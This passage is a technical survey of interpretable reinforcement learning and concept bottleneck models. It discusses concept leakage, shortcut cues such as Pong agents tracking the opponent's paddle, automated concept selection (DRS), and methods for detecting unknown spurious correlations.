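The paddle goes back and forth and misses the ball. With the true heights, it would move down in all four frames. Replacing the detected heights with the true ones would therefore raise the score on the altered game, which would show that the detector is at fault.

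None of the usual precautions against leakage would prevent this fault. The detector learns to rely on the opponent's paddle from the concept error alone, because the paddle is the best evidence of the ball's height when the ball is invisible. A larger λ would only strengthen this reliance.

Replacing predicted concepts with their true values can raise an agent's win rate even when the cause is not a visual shortcut. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to defend a goal in a game of tag, then ran the policies on small wheeled robots. For agents with a strict bottleneck, true concept values raised the win rate from 83% to 84% in simulation, but from 25% to 95% over 20 games on the robots. The robots moved differently from the simulated agents, and the mean squared error of one concept,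 the opponents' relative orientation, grew from 0.10 to 3.48. The part of the policy that chooses actions from the concepts still worked well when it received correct values. Tests in simulation alone would not have shown how badly the detector could fail.

### Object detectors that read the screen

SCoBots avoid the flickering-ball problem because they read positions from the console's memory. This removes most opportunities for leakage, but it assumes that a nearly perfect detector is available.

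Delfosse and colleagues tested how much their agents depend on that assumption. They made the object extractor miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Neural agents that learned under these conditions did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. The researchers did not run this test on the decision trees.

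Errors of this size may matter little in Pong. If the heights of the ball and the agent's paddle each have a typical error of 3 pixels, the difference between them has a typical error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 pixels. The paddle extends 8 pixels above and below its centre, so the agent can usually still hit the ball.

The test measures tolerance of noise, not leakage, because the errors were random. A leaking detector's errors would carry information about the opponent or something else on the screen. Random misses could still encourage the ordinary Pong shortcut if the concept list includes the opponent, because the opponent's paddle indicates the ball's height even when the detector misses the ball.

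In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting replaced the memory reader with a learned extractor. They call the system "end-to-end" because it runs from pixels to actions, although they trained its parts one after another. The extractor learned without labels by redrawing each frame as a background plus separate objects, and the objects' motion provided additional training signals. Another component sorted the objects into classes by appearance, and a tracker matched them from one frame to the next. The remaining steps followed the earlier SCoBots, except that a different algorithm converted the trained network into if-then rules instead of a decision tree.

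The table gives average scores for networks with two hidden layers, using the concept list that worked best for the final rules in each game.

| Policy and source of objects | Pong, pruned list | Boxing, full list |
|---|---|---|
| Network, objects from memory | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network, learned extractor | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, objects from memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, learned extractor | 14.4 | 51.8 |

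With the learned extractor, the agent's score fell sharply in Boxing but only slightly in Pong. The Pong result is surprising because the extractor often failed to find the ball. The tracker may have helped by linking the frames in which the extractor did find it. The network also scored 16.8 with the full list of concepts, and an agent with that list could have relied on the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was missing. Testing on LazyEnemy could distinguish these explanations, whereas scores on the normal game cannot.

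This training method partly protects against the fault in the illustration, because the extractor isn't trained on the reward and an object reported in the wrong place makes the redrawn frame look wrong. But the relation functions receive zeros in place of a missed object, so if the extractor tended to miss the ball when it was near another object, the zeros would carry information about that object.

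The rules are also hard to read. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there are many of them, with long conditions, and that rules with conflicting actions can apply to the same state. When they do, a majority vote chooses the action, so a reader cannot explain the move by pointing to one rule.

### Evidence from the wrong part of the picture

Work on image classifiers suggests that concept detectors often rely on the wrong part of the picture. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) argues that a detector should base each concept only on the part of the picture where the concept appears. It finds that detectors can use evidence from elsewhere even when the data contain no shortcut that would encourage this. It also argues that more accurate predictions do not justify using outside evidence, because such evidence has no bearing on whether the concept is present and the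 accuracy may rest on a spurious correlation. The opponent's paddle in the flickering-ball example is evidence of this sort.

A concept detector can still rely on the wrong evidence after leakage is restricted. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined a model for bird photographs after limiting how much information about the species its concept scores could carry. The model computed its scores from small patches, so the researchers could find the patch that contributed most to each concept. For concepts describing the body, wings and tail, that patch was mostly on the head. This happened because every photograph of a species had the same concept labels, and the head is a good guide to the species, so it served as a proxy for the other parts. Labels made separately for each photograph led to a more balanced result.

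Labels in games normally describe single frames, so this cause is absent. But two objects that nearly always move together could have the same effect. A researcher could check for this by moving the opponent's paddle in the image, leaving the ball where it is, and seeing whether the reported position of the ball changes.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) presents a design meant to prevent the problem during training by deriving each concept from the most relevant regions of the image. This suits a bird's wing better than some game concepts, because a ball's velocity requires more than one frame, and an agent outside the 5-by-5 picture in Clean Up doesn't appear in the image.

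### Agents with an unnamed side channel

Zabounidis and colleagues also trained agents whose action selector received unnamed values alongside the concepts, because an expert's list of concepts may not contain everything the agent needs. In two-against-two games, these agents had 9 concept values and 23 unnamed ones.

The full list had five kinds of concept: whether an opponent was within tagging range, the other team's strategy, which opponent to pursue, and the opponents' relative orientations and positions. The shorter list left out the orientations and positions.

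| Concepts | Side channel | Win rate, two against two | Win rate, three against three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | no | 83% | 74% |
| Shorter list | no | 23% | 27% |
| Shorter list | yes | 51% | 55% |

With the shorter concept list, the side channel roughly doubled the win rate. The averages are imprecise because each combines only two training runs, and the runs with a side channel differed widely. Still, the gain suggests that many of the agents' decisions depended on information outside the named concepts, so the concepts no longer fully explain the policy.

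Zabounidis and colleagues applied a transformation called whitening to keep the unnamed values from duplicating the concepts. Whitening reduces the correlations between them but doesn't make them independent. For example, if an opponent's sideways offset d is distributed symmetrically around zero, d and d² have zero correlation, although d² gives the exact size of the offset. Full whitening also made training less stable, so the researchers often applied it only partially.

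Even perfect separation would do little to help someone find a shortcut. It would keep information about the listed concepts out of the side channel, but the channel could still carry cues that nobody listed. A person cannot correct those cues either, because no one knows what their true values should be. On the robots, the agents with a side channel won 10% of their games, and they won none when their named concepts were corrected.

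### Detectors trained on few labels

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the bottleneck strict and reduces the number of labels instead. Joint training normally requires the true concept values for every state the agent visits, which meant 10 million labelled states in the Pong experiment. LICORICE used 5,000 for Pong and between 300 and 3,000 in four other environments.

The method alternates between training the concept detector and training the action selector. The current policy plays the game, and the program keeps a random selection of the visited states so that they are not all nearly identical. Five trial detectors estimate the concepts in these states, and a person or program labels the states on which the detectors disagree most. The main detector learns from these labels. Ye and colleagues then freeze it while the action selector learns to earn reward, and the cycle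 repeats.

Freezing the detector prevents training on the reward from adding extra information to the concepts. In four of the five environments, including Pong, the detector also passes on only the most likely value of each concept, so the action selector receives nothing else. However, the selector is a neural network, so a person cannot simply read how it uses these values.

It is less certain that the concepts match their names. The list for Pong follows Bastani and colleagues' and omits the opponent's paddle, but the detector works from pixels that include it. With 1,000 labels, the agent got at least 99% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest, although 65% of its concept values were wrong. With 5,000 labels, the error rate fell to 24%, but the score had almost no room to improve. A value counted as wrong even if it missed by a single step on its scale, so many of the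 errors may have been small. Still, a high score clearly did not require accurate concepts. The action selector learned from the detector's output, so it could also have adapted to systematic mistakes.

Choosing which states to label by detector disagreement could miss a shortcut that all the trial detectors share. If all five inferred the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, they would agree in normal play, and the method would select few of those frames for labelling. Frames in which the opponent has fallen behind the ball would be more useful, but the method would select them only if the detectors disagreed there. Adding labelled frames from LazyEnemy would give the detector examples in which the opponent's paddle is a poor guide to the ball's height.

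## Finding a cue that nobody put on the list

Nobody would think of labelling frames from LazyEnemy without already suspecting that agents follow the opponent's paddle. Concept lists seem to face the same difficulty in general, which suggests an objection to them:

1. A reader can see that a policy depends on a cue only if the cue is on the list.
2. A designer puts a cue on the list only after suspecting that it matters.
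3. Anyone who suspects a cue can test it directly, by changing it and watching the agent play.
4. Reading a policy can therefore reveal only shortcuts that someone could have found without it.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so the objection depends on whether they are true.

### Listing a cue without suspecting it

Designers can list a cue without suspecting that a policy will use it as a shortcut. In Pong, the shortcut relied on the opponent's paddle, which was on the list simply because it was one of the objects in the game.

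Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a concept unknown if a researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to a question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Everyone who has played Pong knows about the opponent's paddle, but few people would guess that an agent uses it to locate the ball. As Peng and colleagues point out, an expert or a language model has to specify the concepts of a concept bottleneck beforehand. However, nobody has to specify which of those concepts will matter.

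A list made by software can include details that people overlook. In one variation of Space Invaders, Blüml and colleagues move the player's shields 1 or 3 pixels to the right, a change that people often miss. A list of object coordinates would include the shields' new positions.

A generic list still misses several kinds of cue, including anything its definition of an object excludes. *HackAtari* (Delfosse et al.) mentions CoinRun, a game in which agents learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. A list restricted to small objects the agent can interact with would include the coin but might leave out the end of the level. A reader could notice that the policy never tests the coin's position, but would have to work out what the agent was heading for instead.

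Cues from the history of the game are also easy to miss. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) cites earlier studies in which agents used timers, their own posture or their previous actions to tell how far into an episode they were. If a game always unfolds the same way, the number of steps so far can be enough to choose the next move. The SCoBots list includes each object's present and previous position but no step count.

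A list can also include the right object but describe it with the wrong distinctions. For example, it might include several foot shapes when all that matters is whether a foot is pointed.

### What a list adds to direct testing

Testing an agent in a modified game, such as LazyEnemy in Pong, usually gives better evidence than reading its policy. But each modified game takes work to build, and a list like Seaquest's has more than a thousand pairwise differences, too many to test each one this way. If a readable policy uses only a few dozen of them, the researcher can test those first.

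A program could also replace each listed value in turn and record the effect, as Grupen did in Clean Up. This would not require a readable policy, so the main advantage of reading one is that the search takes less work.

Researchers can also find a failure before they suspect any particular cue. Blüml and colleagues offer more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. If an agent fails when the cars in Freeway stop, researchers can see the failure without knowing which cue the agent relied on, and can start looking for the cue there. However, people chose these variations, so a cue that no variation disturbs will stay hidden. Blüml and colleagues also warn that future agents may overfit to the published variations.

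### Robots with a known gap in the list

A reader can see only listed cues in the tests of a tree. But a missing concept may lower the model's accuracy or its agreement with a teacher, and a person might work back from those errors to the concept. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the experimenters know exactly what is missing.

The task is to classify pictures of fictional robots as Glorps or Drents. There are 7,680 possible robots, which differ in their body parts. Five features count equally towards being a Glorp: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. The full rule computes

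score = 6 × (number of those five features) + 8 if the feet are pointy − 3 if it has knees − 2 if it has elbows − 16.5.

A robot is very probably a Glorp if its score is positive and a Drent if its score is negative. A robot with two of the five features, no knees or elbows, and flat feet scores 12 − 16.5 = −4.5, which indicates a Drent. With pointy feet, the same robot would score 3.5, which indicates a Glorp.

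The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but the training pictures show only six of them. An annotator who saw those pictures might list the six shapes and omit "pointy". Skirzyński and colleagues compare two lists. The correct list has seven concepts, including whether the feet are pointy. The incomplete list has twelve, with the six foot shapes from training in place of "pointy". The test pictures show all ten shapes equally often, so all six foot concepts are false for 40% of the test robots.

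The researchers tested the standard concept bottleneck and three elaborations of it. CEM represents each concept by a set of numbers instead of a single score, ProbCBM represents it by a probability distribution, and ECBM trains concept detection and classification together. All three can pass on information that is in the picture but not in the listed concepts. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% accuracy.

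The table shows accuracy before and after interventions that used the true concept values. These interventions corrected every concept, but only for robots whose classification seemed likely to change.

| Model | Correct list, before | Correct list, after | Incomplete list, before | Incomplete list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
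| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

After the interventions, all four models scored higher than the ordinary network with the correct list, but none did with the incomplete list. CEM came closest, reaching 88.1% when the researchers corrected at most three concepts per robot.

The standard bottleneck failed because no correction can supply a concept that is not on the list. After the interventions, it was right about 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. Under the scoring rule, changing the feet from flat to pointy changes the more likely type for about 47% of the possible robots. A model with no information about the feet would get about half of these wrong, and so be right about 77% of the time. Even with the corrections, then, the model did no better on robots with unfamiliar feet than it would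 have with no information about those feet.

CEM's internal values did contain the missing information. A simple classifier trained on those values for robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on familiar feet instead had between 30% and 90% accuracy on unfamiliar ones across four runs. The part of CEM that chose the robot's type had also learned only from familiar feet, and it made little use of the information about unfamiliar ones.

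An intervention corrects a concept in ProbCBM by replacing the values the model computed from the picture with stored values for "present" or "absent". For a concept that the detector could not recognise, the two sets of stored values were nearly identical, so the correction discarded information from the picture and added almost none.

ECBM uses one internal description of the picture both to detect the concepts and to classify the robot. When the researchers retrained it without the concept part of its training objective, its accuracy before interventions rose by 8 percentage points. Learning the incomplete list of concepts had made the description less useful for classifying robots.

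Leakage therefore cannot reliably replace a missing concept. Even a model with room for unlisted information may not use it well in unfamiliar cases.

Asking a language model to write the list did not solve the problem either. A bottleneck built on such a list was 72.7% accurate, but correcting its concept scores lowered accuracy to 64.1%. Rounding its own scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the bottleneck had evidently been using extra information in the exact scores.

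Skirzyński and colleagues could trace each failure because they had removed the concept themselves. Someone who didn't know about the removal could collect the errors that remained after correcting every concept on the list, then look for something the pictures had in common. Many would show unfamiliar feet. In the same way, someone studying a distilled policy could collect the moments when the tree and its teacher disagree even though the concept values are correct.

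This search works best when the missing concept often changes the answer, as foot shape does. A successful shortcut may leave few errors to examine, as with the earlier Pong teacher that followed the opponent.

### Explaining classifiers with planted artefacts

Other methods are meant to explain a trained network without rebuilding it around a list of concepts. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods can expose a shortcut that the user does not know about.

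The researchers trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, with artefacts planted in some of the pictures. The artefacts were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In one dataset of hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to the pictures of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model relied on an artefact, they added it to pictures from other classes and counted how often the model switched to the artefact's class. A model that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the artefact. To count as normal, a model had to switch less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class.

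The study covered three families of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a map of how much each pixel contributed to the answer.
- Concept activation measures how much the answer depends on a concept that the user has chosen.
- Training-point ranking lists the training pictures that most influenced a particular answer.

A user who knows about the tag can choose X-rays that carry it and check whether the explanation points to it, but a user who doesn't may see only explanations of X-rays without the tag. For that case, the researchers tested whether the explanations differed between a model that relied on the tag and a normal model.

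When the tag was known and visible, feature attribution worked fairly well. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between its maps and an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical.

On pictures without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 between the two kinds of model. The fourth gave 0.64 to 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a user to an unknown artefact. The figures support this less clearly, because a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps from most methods did differ between the models. But a user normally has only one model, with no normal version to compare it with, and would not know what the difference meant.

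Concept activation has the same limitation as a policy's concept list. It could detect the tag or the stripes only when the user tested for them. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the model that relied on the tag and the normal one.

Background blur was even harder to find. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed it, and concept activation failed even when the researchers tested for blur by name. The attribution maps probably failed because they show where the important pixels are, and blur is a property of a large area with no distinctive location. Elapsed time in a game would be similarly hard to mark on a screen.

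When the artefacts were known, training-point ranking responded to all three, with more of the top-ranked pictures containing the artefact if the model relied on it. But the user had to start with a picture containing the artefact and then recognise what the top-ranked pictures had in common.

The attribution maps also gave false positives. For tagged dog photographs, maps from models that did not use the tag had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal map for a model that relied on it. Maps from models that did rely on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88, which is barely different. Someone who suspected the tag could easily have looked at a map and wrongly concluded that the model used it. Concept activation was less prone to this error.

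The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings for models that relied on an artefact.

| Explanation | Not warned about artefacts | Warned about artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
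| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and concept activation clearly rejected the faulty models. This supports the circularity argument for these methods, because the method that worked required someone to name the artefact first.

### A classifier that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people cannot see it. They replace the human reader with a second classifier, which receives one explanation and predicts whether the model being explained relies on an artefact. The classifier's accuracy is the divergence score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

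Cardozo and colleagues trained models to classify simple computer-generated shapes. The artefacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind and was tested on the other 30 of each.

Every method scored above 50%. Attribution maps scored 72% to 83% on the first set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the second. Training-point rankings scored 68% to 89%, and concept-based explanations 57% to 74%. On the second set of shapes, the classifier identified faulty models from attribution maps at least 98% of the time, even when the picture had no artefact and came from an unrelated class.

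This answers one part of Adebayo and colleagues' case. Explanations of ordinary pictures can contain a great deal of information about a planted artefact. But the classifier learned from models with the same artefact it then had to detect, so someone first had to know the artefact and produce dozens of faulty models. A stronger test would train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it can detect reliance on noise.

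The classifier could also be responding to something other than the shortcut. The two groups of models learned from different pictures, which may have changed their internal features in many ways. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that an artefact can affect how a model handles unrelated classes. That would explain the high scores, but it would not help a user identify the artefact.

### Recent searches without a preset list

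Newer methods use language models to suggest the cues. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five classifiers learned the shortcut and did significantly worse when the second sound was absent.

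To find the shortcuts, the researchers masked short segments of each recording to see which ones affected the classifier's answer. They kept the most important tenth and asked six audio-language models to describe it. Another language model looked for descriptions that recurred across 30 recordings of each class but did not fit the other classes. A concept counted only if at least three of the six models supported it.

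The method identified three of the four shortcuts (laughter and two kinds of speech). For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound". In the one case where the classifier had not learned to use the clock, the method did not report it. Some descriptions were wrong, such as "explosion" for applause, and a person still had to decide which concepts were suspicious. Five cases are not many, but the method found laughter without being given a list that included it, which is better evidence against the circularity argument than the divergence scores.

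*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both finding possible shortcuts and testing whether a text classifier uses them. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. A statistical check keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits the text to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's prediction shifts as expected, it depends on that pattern.

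The direct test matters because a pattern in the data may not affect a given model. On the same collection of sentence pairs, the test confirmed nine of ten patterns for the classifier BERT but only six for RoBERTa. The main patterns, word overlap and negation, were already well known. The language model that proposed them may have learned them from published research, so rediscovering them is weak evidence that it could find something new.

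*ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes a way to search for shortcuts without naming them first. It looks for features shared by pictures that belong to different classes but that an image classifier puts in the same one. For instance, the classifier might call a land bird a waterbird because the picture shows water. The result is a shortcut detector, but a person has to work out what it detects. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes finding such correlations as a significant challenge for current methods.

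### When the agent creates the correlation

Two lessons from this work also apply to agents. An explanation of ordinary play may not reveal a cue that nobody already suspects, and a map that highlights an object does not show that the policy relies on it. But an image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, while an agent's actions help determine what it sees next. An agent can therefore create a misleading correlation that was not in the game at the start.

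Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding and demonstrate it in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. It can remember the signal, and at first it needs to. But a trained agent always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. From then on, it can choose the goal from its location alone and ignore the signal.

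Let z be the information that the agent uses, a its action and R the expected reward under its policy. Policy confounding occurs if, for example,

R(z, a) ≠ R(do(z), a),

where do(z) means that someone sets z from outside, without regard to how the agent would normally get there. In the maze, a trained agent that arrives at the green goal always receives a reward of 1. If someone puts the agent there, the reward is 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

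Suau and colleagues tested this by adding ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO then often went to the wrong goal. Deep Q-networks did well when they learned from a store of 100,000 past experiences, which included many different routes, but they also got worse with a store of 10,000. When the environment replaced 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones during training, the problem did not occur in this maze, but random noise was not enough to prevent it in another task.

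A complete concept list might not make this shortcut obvious. A tree that could test both the location and the signal might test only the location once the agent had left the start. Choosing the upper goal from the upper path looks sensible, so the reader would have to notice that the later tests omit the signal and ask what would happen if the agent ended up on the other path.

Searching for correlations before training, as Ravuru and Srivastava do with text, could miss such a cue because the agent has not created it yet. In the maze, an agent that moves at random can reach either path after either signal. But in Pong, the correlation exists even in random play because the game's program moves the opponent. Comparing random play with the trained agent's play could help distinguish these cases if the recordings include the relevant quantities.

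When a researcher tests a cue directly, changing one frame of a game can alter the next action and everything that follows, whereas changing one picture affects only one classification. To measure the cue's immediate effect, the researcher can change it in a saved state and record only the next action. The score over a whole game also includes the effects of the unfamiliar situations the agent reaches after the change.

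A researcher can test an agent for shortcuts without having a particular cue in mind, by starting it in an unusual place or forcing it off its normal route. In another of Suau and colleagues' tasks, the agent normally collects a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the end. Agents trained with PPO did badly when they were started near the door without the key, because they had learned to treat being near the door as a sign that they had the key. This kind of test would be much less likely to expose the shortcut in Pong, because the opponent would keep following the ball even if the agent's paddle were forced off its usual course.

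## Selecting concepts automatically from a candidate list

A list of candidate concepts generated by software can include cues that nobody suspected, but a policy that uses the whole list may be far too long for anyone to read. Someone has to shorten the list and may drop the important cue. In April 2026, Raman and colleagues automated the shortening with Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), an algorithm that keeps the candidate concepts a policy needs to earn reward.

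### Which states a list may merge

In DRS, every concept is a yes-or-no question about the state, such as whether the ball's horizontal velocity is below −1. Dropping a concept merges the states that only this concept told apart, which does no harm if each action works out equally well in all of them. DRS measures how far two states s and s′ are from this ideal by the distance

D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

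The action values Q(s, a) come from a reference policy, usually an agent that has already learned the game without a concept list. In these values, a reward counts for less the later it comes, shrinking by a discount factor γ with every step. The abstraction error of a list is the largest distance between any two states that it merges:

ε = max D(s, s′) over all pairs with g(s) = g(s′).

Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. At each step, the agent can stay or move to a neighboring state, and it receives a reward of 1 if it began the step in state 1 or 3. Suppose only one concept can be selected. "The number is even" merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and the action values within each pair are equal, so ε is 0. "The number is divisible by 3" merges 1, 2 and 4. With γ = 0.9, which fits the paper's figures, staying for one step and then acting optimally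 has a value of 10 in state 1 but only 8.1 in state 2, so ε is 1.9. The best policy with this concept earns 9.1 on average, compared with 9.5 for the best policy with "the number is even".

### Choosing the list

Let x_j be 1 if the list keeps concept j and 0 if it does not. Let Y(s, s′) be 1 if the algorithm counts s and s′ as separated and 0 otherwise. DRS chooses these values to minimise

Σ D(s, s′) × (1 − Y(s, s′)),

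which is the total distance between merged states, under four conditions:

- The list has at most k concepts, so Σ x_j ≤ k.
- Two states count as separated only if at least one concept on the list has different values in them.
- The list separates at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the reference policy takes different actions.
- A pair counts as separated only if every pair with a larger distance does too.

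Raman and colleagues prove that when ρ = 0, the resulting list has the smallest ε possible for its length. But in their experiments they set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the last condition, which had lowered scores in one of the games, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested. That version minimises a total, so it would merge one pair at a distance of 5 rather than ten pairs at a distance of 1, even though this raises ε from 1 to 5.

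Trying every list is impossible, since there are more than 10^54 ways to choose a quarter of the 228 concepts in the Pong bank. DRS instead uses a general-purpose solver to choose the concepts and considers only states that occurred while the reference policy played. In 200,000 steps of Pong, the 228 concepts took only 1,951 different combinations of values, and the solver finished in less than ten minutes.

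### A bound on lost reward

The best policy that uses a given list cannot fall far behind the best policy overall if ε is small enough. For every starting state,

lost value ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

The bound comes from *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017). The proof first shows that merging states distorts the action values by at most ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best can therefore be worse than the best one by up to twice that amount. Since the agent could make such a mistake at every step, the total loss can be larger by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

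The bound is very loose. In the ring of four states, it allows a loss of 2 × 1.9/0.01 = 380, although no policy there can earn more than 10 and the actual loss is at most 0.9. With γ = 0.99, a common choice for games, it becomes

2ε/0.01² = 20,000ε.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005. Suppose Pong's rewards are rescaled so that losing a point counts as 0, an ordinary step as 0.5 and winning a point as 1. If a list merges two states that differ only in whether a certain move loses a point 60 steps later, ε is at least 0.5 × 0.99^60, or about 0.27. The bound on the loss is then about 5,500, well above the largest possible loss of 100.

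Actual losses can be much smaller, but they can also rise suddenly. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in Taxi, a goal-based game, behaviour stayed fairly stable as ε rose to 0.02 and then deteriorated sharply. Once merging states had removed information essential for reaching the goal, the agent could no longer earn any reward.

Even a much tighter bound would not help anyone find a shortcut, because it covers reward only in the game that supplied the action values, and relying on a shortcut need not lower reward there. A list with ε = 0 could therefore support perfect play in normal Pong and still omit the cue that the reference policy used, or include that cue and omit the ball.

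### Five environments and a set of bird photographs

Raman and colleagues compared DRS with three simpler ways of choosing concepts. The first chose concepts at random. The second, called variance, preferred concepts that were true about half the time. The third, called greedy, preferred concepts for which the states where the concept was true had similar action values, and so did the states where it was false. Every method chose a quarter of the bank, and the researchers then trained a new policy on the chosen concepts. The table shows how DRS performed with true concept values, and how DRS and a variant performed with values from learned detectors.

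| Environment | True concept values | Learned detectors |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 159% better than the best alternative | at least 58% better |
| MiniGrid (fetching a key to open a door) | 28% better | near-optimal |
| Pong | poor | near-optimal |
| Boxing | 5% better | near-optimal |
| Glucose (choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient) | 44% better | not tested |

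Some of the large percentages come from low scores. With only two concepts, for example, CartPole policies scored at most 38 out of 100.

The Pong result is odd, since true values should be at least as useful as a detector's estimates of them. Raman and colleagues suggest that the selected concepts make better use of the detectors' uncertainty. But the detectors passed on unrounded scores, so concept leakage could also explain the improvement. In a separate test that varied concept accuracy, 95% was not enough for good play in Pong, although the learned detectors had done well with an accuracy of at least 95%. If that test simulated errors by flipping yes-or-no values, the policy would not have received the extra information that unrounded scores can carry, which would fit the leakage explanation. Rounding the detectors' scores would test this directly.

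In MiniGrid, the policy learned faster with more accurate concepts and eventually scored higher with longer lists. In CartPole, the policy could score only 43 with detectors that were 85% accurate, but it could reach 77 with three concepts at 95% accuracy.

The researchers also tested whether DRS could replace a person's choice of concepts. The usual benchmark of bird photographs has 312 concepts, from which most earlier work uses a hand-picked list of 112. When set to select 112 concepts, DRS selected the same ones. With 80, it came within 0.6% of the hand-picked list's performance. But the variance method also recovered all 112, without using information about which species each photograph showed. The match is therefore weak evidence for decision relevance. It is even weaker evidence about shortcuts, because nobody picked the 112 concepts to expose them.

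The Pong policies in these experiments were neural networks with two layers of 256 units, so a reader would know which 57 concepts went into the network but not how it combined them.

### Two concepts that always agree

DRS cannot choose sensibly between two concepts that have the same value in every state it considers. Suppose a bank for Pong has three concepts: whether the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's own paddle are in the lower half of the screen. The list has room for two. In this example, the opponent follows the ball perfectly, so only four combinations occur:

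| State | Ball low? | Opponent low? | Own paddle low? | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | stay |
| B | no | no | yes | up |
| C | yes | yes | no | down |
| D | yes | yes | yes | stay |

If the best action in each state is worth 0.8 and the other two are worth −0.8, states A and D have a distance of 0 and every other pair has a distance of 1.6. A list with the agent's paddle and either the ball or the opponent separates all four states, so the total that DRS minimises is 0. Only the list with the ball and the opponent does worse, with a total of 3.2, because it merges A with B and C with D.

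The same tie would occur in a larger bank. If two concepts agree in every sampled state, swapping one for the other changes neither the total nor any of the four conditions. The solver's choice could then depend on an incidental detail, such as the order of the concepts in the bank.

If DRS keeps the ball, the new policy has to follow the ball and will still play well if the opponent stops moving. A reader would see no sign of a shortcut, even if the reference policy had relied on the opponent. If DRS keeps the opponent, the new policy has to follow the opponent and will fail on LazyEnemy. Seeing the opponent on the list might make a reader suspect a shortcut, but the selection would have forced the policy to rely on the opponent.

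This is an inference from how the algorithm works, not a result that Raman and colleagues report. They added redundant concepts to the Pong bank, bringing it to more than 400, but only to measure running time, which rose by 23%. They list the kinds of concept that DRS selected for MiniGrid but give no such list for Pong, so it is unclear whether DRS selected the opponent there.

In real Pong, the two heights are very strongly correlated but not identical, so the choice between them would depend on the few states in which they differ. Accurate action values might favour the ball's height, because it determines whether the agent's paddle can hit the ball. But in most of these states the heights differ by only a few pixels, and small errors in the estimated action values could decide which one is selected.

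For learned detectors, Raman and colleagues also offer a variant called DRS-log, which might favour the shortcut. If a concept has different true values in two states and its detector is right with probability δ, the detector's answers differ with probability

δ² + (1 − δ)²,

because it must be right both times or wrong both times. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time about the flickering ball and 98% of the time about the opponent's paddle. The probabilities are then 0.82 for the ball and 0.96 for the opponent. With room for only one of them, DRS-log would choose the opponent because it is easier to see. With room for both, it would have a reason to keep both, since two concepts separate the states more reliably than one.

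### What people and the trained agent contribute

People still choose the candidates. DRS could select the opponent in Pong only because Raman and colleagues included its vertical position and velocity in the bank. The bank also includes the ball's offsets from both paddles, but the paper doesn't mention the distance between the two paddles, which the SCoBots tree tested.

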